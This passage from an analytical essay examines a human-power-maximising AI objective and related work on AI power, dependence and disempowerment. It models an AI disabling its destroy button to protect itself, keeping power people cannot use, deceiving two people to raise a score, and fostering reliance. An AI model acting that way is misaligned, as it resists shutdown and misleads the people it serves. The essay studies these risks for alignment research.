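Once the AI system commits to carrying her, her score returns to 4 bits, although she still cannot reach those 14 places alone. That score is reasonable if the commitment binds the system. In the model, a commitment removes every other action from the system's options, so the system cannot break it. An actual AI system might malfunction, or its operator might change it, and then the resident could reach only the places she can walk to.

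Heitzig and Potham no longer build the worst case into the objective in the 2026 version. Instead, the designer supplies a model of human behaviour, which can include how people adapt to the AI system's past actions. A resident who has used the service for years would probably expect a ride to arrive. The model would then predict that she asks for the ride she needs, and her score would be 4 bits even without a commitment. In this respect, the newer version is less sensitive to dependence than the older one.

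### Growing inequality between people and AI systems

In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham included "not disempower humans (by definition)" in a list of what their AI system would do. In the abstract of an October 2025 talk on the proposal, Heitzig wrote that an agent that fully maximised the measure would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, but only relative to the agent's world model and only for power as the proposal defines it. Such a guarantee is compatible with both AI growth and AI-dependent power, because human power so defined does not fall in either case. The corresponding list in the 2026 version no longer includes the item about disempowerment.

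Both versions mention that inequality between individual people and AI systems might increase. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether this is undesirable, because it would happen only when it increased aggregate human power as measured by $L$. Their footnote calling a power-seeking AI system a debatable problem relies on a similar condition, that human power grows along with the AI system's.

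The soft policy does not guarantee that condition. When AI growth leaves $L$ unchanged, the AI system is as likely to choose that growth as to do nothing, so inequality can increase without any gain for people. The policy can also select actions that lower $L$, though less often.

Even when $L$ rises, people may become less able to manage without the AI system. Suppose each of the ten people starts with 4 bits that do not depend on any AI system. The AI system then reorganises their town so that each person has 5 bits, 4 of which exist only while it helps. If the arrangement lasts, $P$ rises from 0.68 to 1.68 and $L$ rises with it. Aggregate human power has increased by Heitzig and Potham's measure, but each person would have only 1 bit left if the AI system stopped helping.

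## Why would an AI that maximises human power gain power itself?

Most ways of making people more powerful require an AI system to gain some capability first. To let someone out of a locked room, for instance, it must get the key. Under Heitzig and Potham's objective, the only drawback of gaining capability is the time it takes, so the system has a reason to gain it whenever that helps raise human scores later. It has no reason to give the capability up afterwards unless that would raise human scores too.

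### Results that only the AI system can use

Heitzig and Potham use the term "inadvertent power seeking" for cases like the earlier research example. In the 2025 version, they work through a simpler case. A robot faces a row of boxes full of switches, and each switch controls a separate aspect of the world. A person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot can open boxes, hand over switches and operate the ones it keeps, but it cannot talk.

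The robot opens a box, hands over the readable switches and moves on to the next box. It keeps the rest because they would be useless to the person and handing them over would delay the next box. If each box holds ten switches and four are readable, five boxes give the person 20 bits of power and the robot 30. The robot doesn't use the switches it keeps, because it doesn't know how the person would want them set and operating them takes time.

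This restraint disappears if the robot must operate every switch it kept from the last box before it can get the next one. The robot then changes those aspects of the world without knowing whether she would approve, because the next box will make her more powerful.

The result also depends on the robot being unable to talk. If it could promise to operate its 30 switches on request, the person's score could rise to 50 bits, but 30 of those bits would last only as long as the robot kept its promise. The case would then be closer to AI-dependent power than to AI growth.

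### The pause and destroy buttons

An AI system that makes people more powerful can have a reason to stop them from switching it off. Heitzig and Potham study this in a model with one person, a pause button and a destroy button. The person can undo a pause but not destruction. She can achieve $y$ goals while the AI system is active and only $x$ while it is paused or destroyed. Each working button adds one more goal, because she might want to use it.

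The 2026 version describes $x$ and $y$ as bits, but its formulas work only if they are numbers of goals, as in the 2025 version. The simulated person with values of 100 and 90 therefore has 6.64 bits of power with the AI system's help and 6.49 without it.

At each step, the AI system expects her to choose a pause with probability $p$ and destruction with probability $q$, if the buttons allow it. It has three policies to choose from, and it prefers the one with the lowest expected $D$, the discounted sum of disempowerment over time. With $\xi = \eta = \rho = 1$ and discount factor $\gamma$, the formulas are

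$$D_{\text{neither}} = \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,y}, \qquad D_{\text{pause}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1-\gamma p}{y+1} + \frac{\gamma p}{x+1}\right),$$

$$D_{\text{both}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-q)}\left(\frac{1-\gamma p}{y+2} + \frac{\gamma p}{x+2} + \frac{\gamma q}{(1-\gamma)\,x}\right).$$

If $y = 100$, $x = 90$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, and the AI system expects her to choose a pause 5% of the time and destruction 1% of the time, then disabling both buttons gives 1.000, enabling only the pause button gives 0.995, and enabling both gives 1.048. The AI system therefore lets her pause it but not destroy it. Heitzig and Potham find the same choice in their simulation with these values of $x$, $y$ and $\gamma$ whenever $p$ is below about 1/11 and $q$ is not negligible.

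The figure of 1/11 reflects a trade-off. A working pause button gives the person 101 goals instead of 100 while the AI system is active, but only 91 while it is paused. If every goal counted equally, the gain of one and the loss of nine would balance at about $p = 1/10$, but the objective gives slightly more weight to losses, so they balance at about 1/11. If the AI system expects more frequent pauses than that, it disables the pause button.

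The AI system disables the destroy button much more readily because destruction is permanent. At a discount factor of 0.99, a permanent loss counts about as much as 100 steps of the same loss. In this example, the AI system would enable the destroy button only if it expected her to press it less than about once every 1,200 steps.

Heitzig and Potham expect such a system to protect its own existence because it calculates that people can do more with its help, even though its objective places no value on that existence. They also describe the system as corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it, but in this model that holds only while correction takes little measured power away from people.

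### Becoming indispensable

The more a person's power depends on the AI system, the more she loses when she switches it off. The formulas above give the following limits for someone who can attain 100 goals with the AI system's help, again at a discount factor of 0.99. The "destroy" column assumes that she never pauses the system.

| Goals she can attain without help | Pause button stays enabled if she pauses at most | Destroy button stays enabled if she presses it at most |
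|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 step in 11 | 1 step in 1,200 |
| 50 | 1 step in 97 | 1 step in 10,300 |
| 10 | 1 step in 810 | 1 step in 92,000 |

In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham concluded that an AI system would rarely disable both buttons. They calculated that, when each button has a 1% chance of being used, the system would disable both only if the person could attain no more than about one goal without help. The 2026 formulas raise this threshold to about 49 goals, so the system would disable both buttons in more cases.

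A change that raises $y$ can be worth making for the AI system even if it lowers $x$. The system gains nothing from lowering $x$ itself, and while either button works, it has a reason to keep $x$ high, because she may have to manage without it. But suppose the AI system could reorganise her life so that she could attain 110 goals with its help and only 50 without it, compared with 100 and 90 before. If she pauses it 5% of the time, the best value of $D$ before the change is 0.995. After the change, it would be 0.953 with the pause button enabled and 0.909 with both buttons disabled. The AI system would therefore make the change and disable both buttons.

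From then on, the AI has no reason to preserve her ability to do things alone, because $x$ does not appear in the formula for disabling both buttons. That ability could fall to zero without changing the AI's choices. The optional assumption that the AI system might break down would bring $x$ back into the calculation.

People can also come to depend on an AI system that only gives advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models the share $r$ of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message, this share becomes

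$$r_{t+1} = (1-d)\,r_t + c\,(1-r_t),$$

where $c$ is how strongly the message builds reliance and $d$ is how quickly reliance fades. If every message has $c = 0.1$ and nothing fades, a person who starts out ignoring the advice follows it more than half the time after seven messages. Building reliance is an investment, which pays off only if the adviser cares enough about later rounds. In Oberman's worked example, the best strategy for the adviser never includes building reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but does in sessions of sixteen.

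Oberman's adviser seeks approval rather than human power, so the switch at sixteen rounds doesn't carry over to Heitzig and Potham's objective. The more relevant difference is how power is measured. Oberman counts only what a person can guarantee whatever the adviser says. By this definition, relying more on the adviser never increases the person's power, provided that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do alone and that the person ignores its messages when acting alone. Heitzig and Potham calculate their score assuming that the adviser behaves as predicted, so the score can rise as the person relies more on good advice.

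### Commitments and confirmation

Heitzig and Potham also derive incentives that could restrain such a system, including one to make binding commitments, as in the earlier example with tasks A and B. They prove a general version for one perfectly rational person and an AI system that fully maximises the objective. They assume that her goals don't concern the commitment itself and that she considers any action possible unless the system has ruled it out. The system then does at least as well by committing at the start to the policy it would have followed anyway.

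Such a commitment makes the AI system predictable, and it reduces AI-held power in one respect, because the system can no longer switch to another policy. But the system still commits to the policy it would have chosen anyway, even if that policy is to disable the destroy button.

It also cannot explain every detail of a complicated policy, so Heitzig and Potham consider a limited number of buttons, each labelled with one policy. The AI system chooses the set of policies that best serves her possible goals. With eight buttons, she has a real choice, but only among the eight policies the AI system selected.

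The objective can even reward an AI system for misleading people about each other. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which two people, each with a single goal, choose whether to cooperate. If they predict each other correctly, only one cooperates, and their chances of success are 1/3 and 1. If the AI system convinces each that the other will not cooperate, both do best by cooperating, and each succeeds with probability 3/4. At $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, the deception raises $P$ from −3.32 to −1.83. The AI system can do this because it has influence over their beliefs, a form of power that the measure does not include.

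Asking for confirmation is a simpler safeguard. Suppose a person orders one of two tasks and makes a mistake 10% of the time, both when giving the order and when confirming it. Each round of confirmation catches some mistakes but causes delay and gives her another chance to make one. At a discount factor of 0.99 and $\zeta = 2$, her power is 0.67 bits if the AI system obeys at once, 0.89 if it asks once and 0.88 if it asks twice, so it asks once. In the 2025 version, two requests came out best because the formula did not discount the final, successful round.

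This gives people some protection against their own mistakes, especially when an action is irreversible. It has little effect on the growth of the AI system's power, because nobody orders the robot to keep the unreadable switches or orders the adviser to encourage reliance.

### When soft maximisation stops the growth

Because of its soft policy, the AI system sometimes takes actions that score badly, and it can anticipate this when deciding how much power to acquire. Heitzig and Potham return to the boxes and suppose that some of the robot's switches would destroy the world, and that the robot has a small chance of operating one by mistake. If the share of such switches rises from box to box, the expected loss eventually outweighs what the person would gain from another box, and the best choice is to stop.

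This gives the AI system a reason to limit its own power, but only when that power could destroy people's options by accident. The system would still accumulate harmless switches. Making the policy softer would make the robot want to stop earlier, but it would also make the robot more likely to open another box by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could assume a very error-prone policy when predicting its future behaviour and follow a more reliable one when acting.

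A soft policy has another drawback: it weakens the incentive to allow pauses as well as the incentive to prevent destruction. The proof about the two buttons assumes full maximisation, under which small differences in score decide the outcome. In the example with 100 and 90 goals, the three policies have values of $D$ between 0.995 and 1.048. At $\beta_r = 5$, an AI system that had to choose one of these policies permanently would enable only the pause button 36% of the time, disable both buttons 36% of the time and enable both 28% of the time.

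### Evidence from simulated agents

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid world with a robot and a simulated person behind a locked door. The person wanted to reach a particular square, but the robot did not know which one and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

The experiment shows that an AI system can learn a useful sequence of actions from a measure of human power alone. It cannot show whether the system would accumulate power, because Heitzig and Potham did not measure the robot's power and the robot could acquire little beyond the key. For part of each run, the robot alone controlled whether the person could get through the door, then gave up that control because doing so raised her score. The experiment also involved only one person, so it did not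 test how the objective distributes power.

Yang and colleagues studied what happens to a bystander whom an AI assistant's objective leaves out. The bystanders were simulated agents representing humans, and the study did not measure power held by AI. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts of walls and boxes on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. In each layout, they trained one assistant to raise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach an inferred goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random.

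| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Greater capability did not always harm the bystander more. Among assistants trained to raise the user's empowerment, those that could move any box did less harm than those that had to stand next to a box to move it. Yang and colleagues suggest that being able to move any box gave assistants more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. The ability to freeze the bystander for three steps made a large difference only for the assistants trained on the user's inferred goal. The other assistants predicted the future as if the bystander moved at random, which may have given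 them less reason to freeze her.

In the layouts with the greatest losses, some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. Others left the bystander boxed into a corner because the user's goal never appeared there. None of these assistants had an objective concerning the bystander.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which such losses must occur. Suppose that, after discounting, the trained assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense four more times than the random one does, and the bystander loses at least half a bit each time. She then ends up worse off unless she gains at least two bits from the assistant's other effects.

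The study counts any fall in empowerment, however small, so rates near 50% do not show that the assistants usually did more harm than good. The 96% rate is much harder to attribute to chance. Yang and colleagues define empowerment using the agents' actual policies, but they estimate it by having the person being measured act at random after her first move and everyone else act at random throughout. The estimates can therefore reflect a blocked path but not an assistant's plan to keep it blocked.

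Even so, the study supports the general point that raising one party's measured power can lower the power of someone the measure omits. AI growth differs in that the omitted party, the AI, gains power.

In 106 of a further 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues found that an assistant that raised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. An assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts, with no significant change in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

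No published experiment appears to have tracked both human power and the AI system's power while the system was acting to raise human power. Oberman defines both kinds of power in one model, measuring the AI adviser's power by how far it can move events away from what the person would have done by default, but the results are theoretical. Heitzig and Potham have announced a companion paper that will test their approach empirically.

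## Is anything lost if humans keep their power while AI systems gain more?

Absolute disempowerment, as in common loss, is clearly bad for people. Relative disempowerment, as in AI growth, reduces only their share of all power, and it is less clear that they lose anything by it. That depends partly on how AI systems would use their power and partly on why power matters to people.

### The case that people lose nothing

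One party can gain power without anyone else losing it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) gives the example of a researcher who develops a cure for cancer. The cure makes the researcher rich and the patients healthy, so all of them can do more. If an AI system found the cure, the patients would gain just as much.

The capability approach supports the same answer, because each person in AI growth can attain the same 16 goals as before. Anyone who thinks these people are worse off has to name something these people could do before and can't do now. Heitzig and Potham leave the question open.

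Treating growth in AI power as bad in itself is also risky. An optimising agent could then improve its score by disabling an AI system, even though no person would gain any options. This resembles levelling down, and it would make people worse off if the system had been doing useful work for them.

### When AI power costs people theirs

Bales shows that we confuse two kinds of power if we argue that power always comes at someone's expense, so AI systems can gain it only by taking it from people. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, which is roughly what bits measure here. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Illegitimate power over people always disempowers them, but the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power concern power-to, since money or technology helps with almost any goal. Even power-over can be harmless. A basketball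 coach doesn't disempower players by deciding how they train, if they consent and it benefits them.

Bales then separates three forms of human disempowerment, which apply to AI growth in different ways.

| Form | What happens to people | Does it occur in AI growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Someone has illegitimate power over them | Only if the AI system can interfere in their affairs |
| Incapacitation | They lose the capacity to build good lives | No, if the 4 bits cover what a good life needs |
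| Disenfranchisement | Humanity loses influence over how civilisation develops | Yes, if that influence depends on its share of power |

An AI system might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering with its plans. Either motive makes sense only if the system's capabilities fall in a middle range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker system couldn't control people, and a much stronger one would gain little from their work and have little to fear from them. Bales thinks this middle range may not exist, because any system able to control people might already be so capable that it has no need to.

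Force would also have to work better than trade. If an AI system used force, people could retaliate with help from its rivals or from AI systems they still controlled. Trade might leave people with all the power they had, although Bales notes that critics see some international trade institutions as a way for one country to control others.

AI systems could also harm people by acquiring resources, whether or not people were useful or threatening to them. A system whose goals covered vast areas and long periods might keep taking land and energy until people had too little left. A system with modest goals would stop early, but many such systems together could have the same effect. The harm depends largely on whether the resource is limited. A new mining technique can increase everyone's supply of a metal, but a system that buys up the accessible ore leaves less for others.

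In the closest case Bales discusses, people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. People can still run a flourishing society, but they have no say in most of what civilisation does. Bales calls this disenfranchisement and leaves open whether it counts as disempowerment. He thinks the answer depends partly on whether the AI civilisation would be morally good. If the AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have more influence in a shared society once it existed, but it wouldn't follow that people should create that society.

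In this case people have no less power than they do today, since they don't control the galaxy now, but they have less than they would if they settled it themselves. A long-term objective such as $L$ would favour human settlement if the optimising agent could bring it about, but it would show no decline from the present.

Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly likely if AI systems become far more capable than people and pursue unlimited goals, but he regards the arguments for both assumptions as speculative. A growth in AI power alone therefore doesn't entail that people will lose power, and each of the four arguments below needs a further premise.

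### Conflict

People's power scores may be accurate only while the AI system doesn't oppose them. This argument depends on three premises: designers calculate the scores from how they expect the system to behave, a more powerful system could do more damage if it behaved differently, and there is a real chance that it will behave differently.

Heitzig and Potham's score satisfies the first premise because it averages over the AI system's own policy. Whether the second premise holds depends on what the new capabilities are. In AI growth, the system's 40 bits concern separate matters, so it couldn't take away any of the people's options, whatever it did.

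The premise becomes true if the case changes slightly. Suppose a resident can walk to any of 16 places without help. An AI system then installs gates on the paths to 14 of them. The gates stay open unless the system closes them. Her score is still 4 bits, and would be even if someone switched the system off. But if the system closed its gates, her score would fall to 1 bit. She is vulnerable to the system's opposition, though she doesn't depend on its help as people with AI-dependent power do.

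The likelihood of opposition depends on how much the goals of people and AI systems conflict. One mathematical result and a few simulations are relevant to this.

### Total power when one side's gain is the other's loss

In 2021, Jacob Stavrianos, whom the AI safety researcher Alex Turner mentored, proved a result about power in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number $c$. Each player $i$ has a range of possible goals $t_i$. Her power is the best expected reward she could get for each goal, averaged over her goals, if the other players keep to their present strategies:

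$$\text{POWER}(i, \sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i} \max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i}).$$

Here $a_i$ is her action, $f_i$ is her expected reward and $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the others' strategies. The unit is reward rather than bits. Stavrianos proved that in a constant-sum game

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i, \sigma) \ge c,$$

and that the two sides are equal exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. The proof is short. The best reward a player could get is at least as high as the reward she actually gets, and the actual rewards add up to $c$.

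For example, suppose a person and an AI system divide ten hectares of land, and each can either claim land or wait. If both do the same thing, each gets five hectares. If only one claims, the claimant gets eight and the other gets two.

| What they are doing | Person's power | AI system's power | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Only the AI system claims | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Both claim | 5 | 5 | 10 |

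When the AI system starts claiming, its power stays at 8 because it could already have got eight hectares by claiming. The person's power falls from 8 to 5 because she can no longer take advantage of the system's waiting. Once both claim, their combined power equals the ten hectares and can't fall further.

AI growth cannot occur between two equilibria of games with the same constant sum, because any power the AI system gained would have to come from the person. Stavrianos suggests that power becomes scarcer as agents get better at taking their opportunities.

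The result doesn't extend to general-sum games, in which the total reward can change, because the proof relies on $c$ being fixed. As a small example of AI growth, suppose the person and the AI system farm separate fields instead. The most she can harvest is five tonnes, while better methods raise the AI system's best harvest from five tonnes to 50. Total power goes from 10 to 55, both are doing as well as they can, and she has lost nothing.

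At the other extreme, where all players have identical rewards, Stavrianos suspects that each has as much power as if the others did exactly what that player wanted. That would require good coordination, however. Suppose two players get 10 each if both choose a bridge, 4 each if both choose a tunnel, and nothing if they choose differently. If both have settled on the tunnel, neither can get more than 4 by switching alone, so each has a power of 4 rather than 10.

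Most relations between people and AI systems probably lie between these extremes, and Stavrianos left those cases to later research. Turner has since cautioned against treating reward functions as an AI system's goals, because rewards shape a system during training but don't necessarily become what it pursues. His warning makes the result harder to apply to trained systems, though it doesn't affect the proof.

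### Simulations with unrelated goals

In 2022, Edouard Harris examined some of the cases in between by simulating a person and an AI system moving around small grids. For each of many randomly drawn goals, the person first learned to act while the AI system moved at random. Harris then kept the person's learned behaviour fixed and trained the AI system to pursue its own goal alongside her. He measured each agent's power at a given pair of positions as the future reward it could expect from there, averaged over possible goals.

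On a grid of nine squares, the person's power and the AI system's power were perfectly correlated when they shared a goal. The person even had slightly more power when the AI system was in the central square and she was in a corner than when they swapped places. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation between their power was about −0.5, so positions that were good for the AI system tended to be bad for the person. This conflict disappeared once the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2, although that figure depends on how Harris mixed shared and unrelated goals.

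The correlation also stayed negative in a 31-square maze where the agents had unrelated goals. Harris then added a rule that the two agents couldn't occupy the same square. This reduced the conflict between agents that planned only a short way ahead, since both did better by keeping apart. It made the conflict worse for agents that planned further ahead, because the AI system could trap the person in a dead-end corridor. Signs that the AI system had this option appeared quite suddenly as Harris made the agents plan further ahead.

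These early toy results give the conflict argument only modest support. Harris compared different positions in the same grid, so the correlations don't show human power falling as an AI system becomes more capable. The simulated person also never adapted to the AI system. Each goal assigned a separate value to every pair of positions, so either agent could change the other's reward just by moving. The setup therefore excludes cases where an AI system's power grows but the two sides have separate concerns. Harris describes the findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples.

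### Positional goods

Achieving some goals depends on how much power a person has compared with others. Economists call the things people compete for in this way positional goods, and scarce land is a typical example. The argument that humans lose something when they keep their power but AI systems gain more assumes both that people have such goals and that AI systems, or those who use them, compete for the same things.

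Votes show how large the effect can be. Suppose eleven people choose between two candidates, and ten of them vote as if by tossing a coin. The eleventh person's vote decides the result when the others split evenly, which happens 25% of the time, and her candidate wins 62% of the time. Now suppose ten copies of an AI system also get a vote and always vote together for a candidate chosen at random. She still has one vote, but it matters only if all ten other people oppose the copies, which happens about 0.1% of the time, and her candidate's chance of winning falls to 50%.

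Money can work similarly. Heitzig and Potham suggest that power might rise in proportion to money when people can pay others to make independent choices in their favour. A person with 12 coins can hire four helpers at 3 coins each. If each helper settles one yes-or-no question as she wishes, she has 4 bits of power. If an AI system bids the price up to 6 coins, she can hire only two helpers and has 2 bits, although she still has all her money. The helpers earn more, so the total effect on people could be positive or negative.

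In both examples, the person's chance of attaining some goal falls, so her score falls if the designer has listed that goal. If four of her 16 goals are positional and she loses all four, her power drops from 4 bits to 3.58. The case then no longer counts as AI growth, because she can do less than before. If the designer has listed only goals that don't depend on what others have, her score stays at 4 bits despite the loss. The positional argument therefore reveals a fault in the list of goals, but it doesn't show that people lose anything when they can still attain all their goals, including positional ones.

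### Domination

The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. *Digital Domination* (2025) illustrates this view, known as republican liberty, with an enslaved person whose kindly master never interferes but could. Applying this view to AI growth requires assuming that such unfreedom is bad in itself, that the AI system can interfere with people, and that people can't control how it uses that ability.

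The rival view counts only actual or likely interference as a loss of freedom. *Digital Domination* cites Carter (2008) as a defender of this view. The two views differ about the town with the gates if the AI system is certain never to close them. The resident then has nothing to fear from conflict and can always walk to all 16 places, but on Pettit's view she is still unfree as long as the AI system alone decides whether to close the gates.

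Whether the AI system has the capacity to interfere with people depends on what it has power over. Forty bits of power over matters that don't concern people give it no such capacity, but a single bit could be enough if that bit determines whether all the gates are open or closed. Bales thinks AI systems would plausibly dominate people in Pettit's sense if they ran crucial military and economic systems and used them to gain wealth and political power. He allows an exception if the AI systems set up institutions that limit what any AI system can do to people.

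People's control over an AI system also depends on how its capabilities compare with theirs. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) contrasts an AI system with an independent central bank, whose mandate legislators can change and occasionally do. A formal right to override a far more capable AI system would give people little control if they couldn't exercise it in practice. Republican theorists usually respond to domination by reforming the institution responsible, but this is harder when the domination comes from the gap in capability.

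Sharing the benefits of AI more widely wouldn't answer the objection either. As *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) explains, domination depends less on who receives the benefits than on whether one party's influence over another's choices is legitimate. The domination argument is therefore the only one of the four that implies a loss even if no person ever has fewer options. Someone who values freedom only for the options it provides can reasonably reject this argument.

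### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues give a causal reason to worry about relative disempowerment. In *Position*, the 2025 conference version of their paper, they argue that economies and states have served human interests reliably only because they needed people to take part. If AI systems replace people in most roles, that need disappears. A gain in AI power that takes nothing from people today could then lead to an absolute loss later.

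Suppose a government collects 40 units of tax from its citizens and 4 from AI companies. If the citizens stopped paying, it would lose 91% of its revenue, so it has a strong reason to listen to them. If AI companies later pay 40 units, the same protest would cost the government half its revenue, and if they pay 400, it would cost 9%. The citizens can still withhold 40 units, but the government has much less reason to listen to them because those units are a smaller share of its revenue.

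This change can limit what people can do. *Who's in Charge?* describes how people excluded from central institutions have fewer ways to influence them, and so to express their values through them. Kulveit and colleagues add that pressures in different areas reinforce one another. For example, people might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing them could use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion.

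The argument's weakest premise is that institutions serve people only because they need them. Many states support retired people, partly because of laws and moral commitments. But retired people can vote, and most workers expect to retire, so this example doesn't show that such support would survive if nobody's work were needed.

Another premise is that people won't stop the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, observes that they assume AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. In one scenario, AI systems come to run society unchallenged. Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance would be difficult, but it might still succeed. Their argument describes a plausible way for relative disempowerment to become absolute, but doesn't establish how likely this is.

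### What a better score for people could capture

A designer could account for positional losses by listing more goals, and for conflict by scoring people as if AI systems opposed them. In the town with the gates, the resident would then score 1 bit instead of 4 as soon as the system could close the paths. This score would also address much of the domination argument, because it falls even if the system never uses its power.

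To calculate that score, though, the designer has to know what the AI system could do to people and what they could do to stop it. The model therefore has to include some of the AI system's power, even if the final measure doesn't count that power separately. It only needs to include the system's power to interfere with people, which may be a small fraction of its total power.

The causal argument requires recording more than the power humans hold. A long-term measure such as $L$ gives early warning only if the optimising agent predicts that institutions will stop serving people. Without that prediction, the warning sign in the tax example is the citizens' falling share of revenue, which nobody can calculate from the citizens' 40 units alone. Nor can anyone calculate humanity's influence over civilisation from human power alone in the galaxy example, where the AI systems' power may never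 affect anything on Earth.

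## Does it help to count the power that AI systems hold?

A measure that counts only human power misses growth in the power that AI systems hold. A designer could account for AI power by adding the AI system to the population whose power the measure combines, by comparing its power with people's, or by lowering the score as its power grows. The choice matters because the simplest option makes the measure worse.

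### The AI system as an eleventh member

In the formula for $P$, each member adds $2^{-\xi I}$ to a sum, and $P$ falls as the sum grows. If the ten people and the AI system all count as members, the sum at the start is 11/16 and $P$ is 0.54 at $\xi = 1$. In AI growth, the AI system's term shrinks from 1/16 to about a trillionth. The sum falls to 10/16 and $P$ rises to 0.68, so AI growth counts as progress on this measure.

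This follows from axiom P4, under which an all-powerful newcomer leaves $P$ unchanged and a weaker one lowers it. A weak AI system keeps $P$ below its human-only value of 0.68, and $P$ rises back to that value as the system grows. The axiom also limits this rise to 0.14, which is enough to hide a fall in each person's outcomes from 16 to about 14.5. A plain total can hide much more. With the AI system included, the total is 44 bits both before and after common loss, because the 30 bits that people lose reappear in the AI system's entry.

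$P$ also gives priority to whoever has the least power, and once AI systems are counted, that may be an AI system. A newly started copy with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, while the ten people together add 0.625. Giving that copy its first bit would raise $P$ by 0.53, but giving every person another bit would raise it by only 0.31. So an agent built to protect people from disempowerment would help the copy first.

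Changing the parameters would not solve the problem. Axiom P2 makes $P$ rise whenever one member gains and nobody loses, which is what happens in AI growth once the AI system is a member. To treat AI growth as a loss, a measure must either compare AI systems with people or give AI-held power a negative sign.

### A relative measure that includes AI systems

The Gini coefficient of all eleven members rises from 0 to 0.41 in AI growth, so including the AI system is enough to make a relative measure respond. However, the coefficient doesn't show whether the inequality lies among people or between people and AI systems. The Theil index, another measure from income statistics, can separate the two. *Energy Justice and Equity* (2023) gives it in a compact form:

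$$T = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $q_i$ is member $i$'s share of all power and $p_i = 1/n$ is the share that member would have under equality. The index is 0 when all $n$ members are equal and $\ln n$ when one has everything. If the members fall into groups, it splits into two parts:

$$T = \underbrace{\sum_g s_g T_g}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g s_g \ln\frac{s_g}{m_g}}_{\text{between groups}}.$$

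Group $g$ holds a share $s_g$ of the power and contains a share $m_g$ of the members. $T_g$ is the index calculated within that group. *Multilevel Decomposition of Generalized Entropy Measures Using Constrained Bayes Estimation* (2025), which analyses regional data from Japan, interprets the between-group part as the inequality that would remain if every household had its region's average income.

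In AI growth, people are ten elevenths of the members and hold half the power, so

$$T = \tfrac12 \ln 0.55 + \tfrac12 \ln 5.5 \approx 0.55.$$

All of this lies between the groups, because the people are equal and there is only one AI system. Common loss scores 1.34, out of a possible 2.40 for eleven members. *The Census and the Second Law* (2017), which applies the index to seats in the US House of Representatives, calls this kind of split essential and notes that the Gini coefficient lacks one.

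The within-group part is easy to misread, though. If five of the people have 6 bits each and the other five have 2 each, it is 0.12 at the start and 0.07 after AI growth. Nothing has changed among the people, so the drop doesn't mean they have become more equal. It happens because the formula weights inequality among people by their share of all power, and that share has fallen.

A related index, Theil's L, weights each group by its number of members instead. AI growth then doesn't change the within-group part, but copying the AI system reduces it. A designer also can't simply put these weights into the first index. *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (2026) points out that the remainder, which should measure the gap between groups, can then be zero or negative even when the groups differ. For example, if one person held all 40 human bits and the AI system held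 8, the remainder would be −0.15, although the AI system would have twice the power of the average person. It is safer to calculate $T_g$ for people alone and report it separately.

The case with many copies is a more serious problem, because the index is 0. The between-group part compares averages, and the average copy has 4 bits, as does the average person. A thousand copies with 4 bits each would also give 0, even though people would hold only 40 of 4,040 bits, or about 1%. Comparing averages makes sense for regions, since a region with more inhabitants needs more income, but it makes much less sense to let an AI system's claim to power grow with the number of its copies.

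An agent acting to lower the index could exploit this by replacing one system that has 40 bits with ten copies that have 4 bits each, which would lower the index from 0.55 to 0. If the copies worked together, they could still produce the same $2^{40}$ combinations of outcomes.

### The human share

The human share avoids this by comparing totals. It divides human power by the sum of human and AI-held power:

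$$S = \frac{H}{H + A}.$$

In the table, the index, the share and $P$ all include the AI systems. Where AI-dependent power has two values, the first counts the 30 shared bits on both sides and the second counts them only on the AI system's side.

| Case | $P$ with AI systems as members | Theil index | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.54 | 0 | 91% |
| Common loss | −2.32 | 1.34 | 23% |
| AI growth | 0.68 | 0.55 | 50% |
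| AI-dependent power | 0.68 or −2.32 | 0.46 or 1.34 | 54% or 23% |
| One owner | 0.68 | 0.55 | 50% |
| Many copies | −0.32 | 0 | 50% |

Only the human share moves in the right direction in all five cases. It is also the same whether one system holds 40 bits or ten copies hold 4 bits each.

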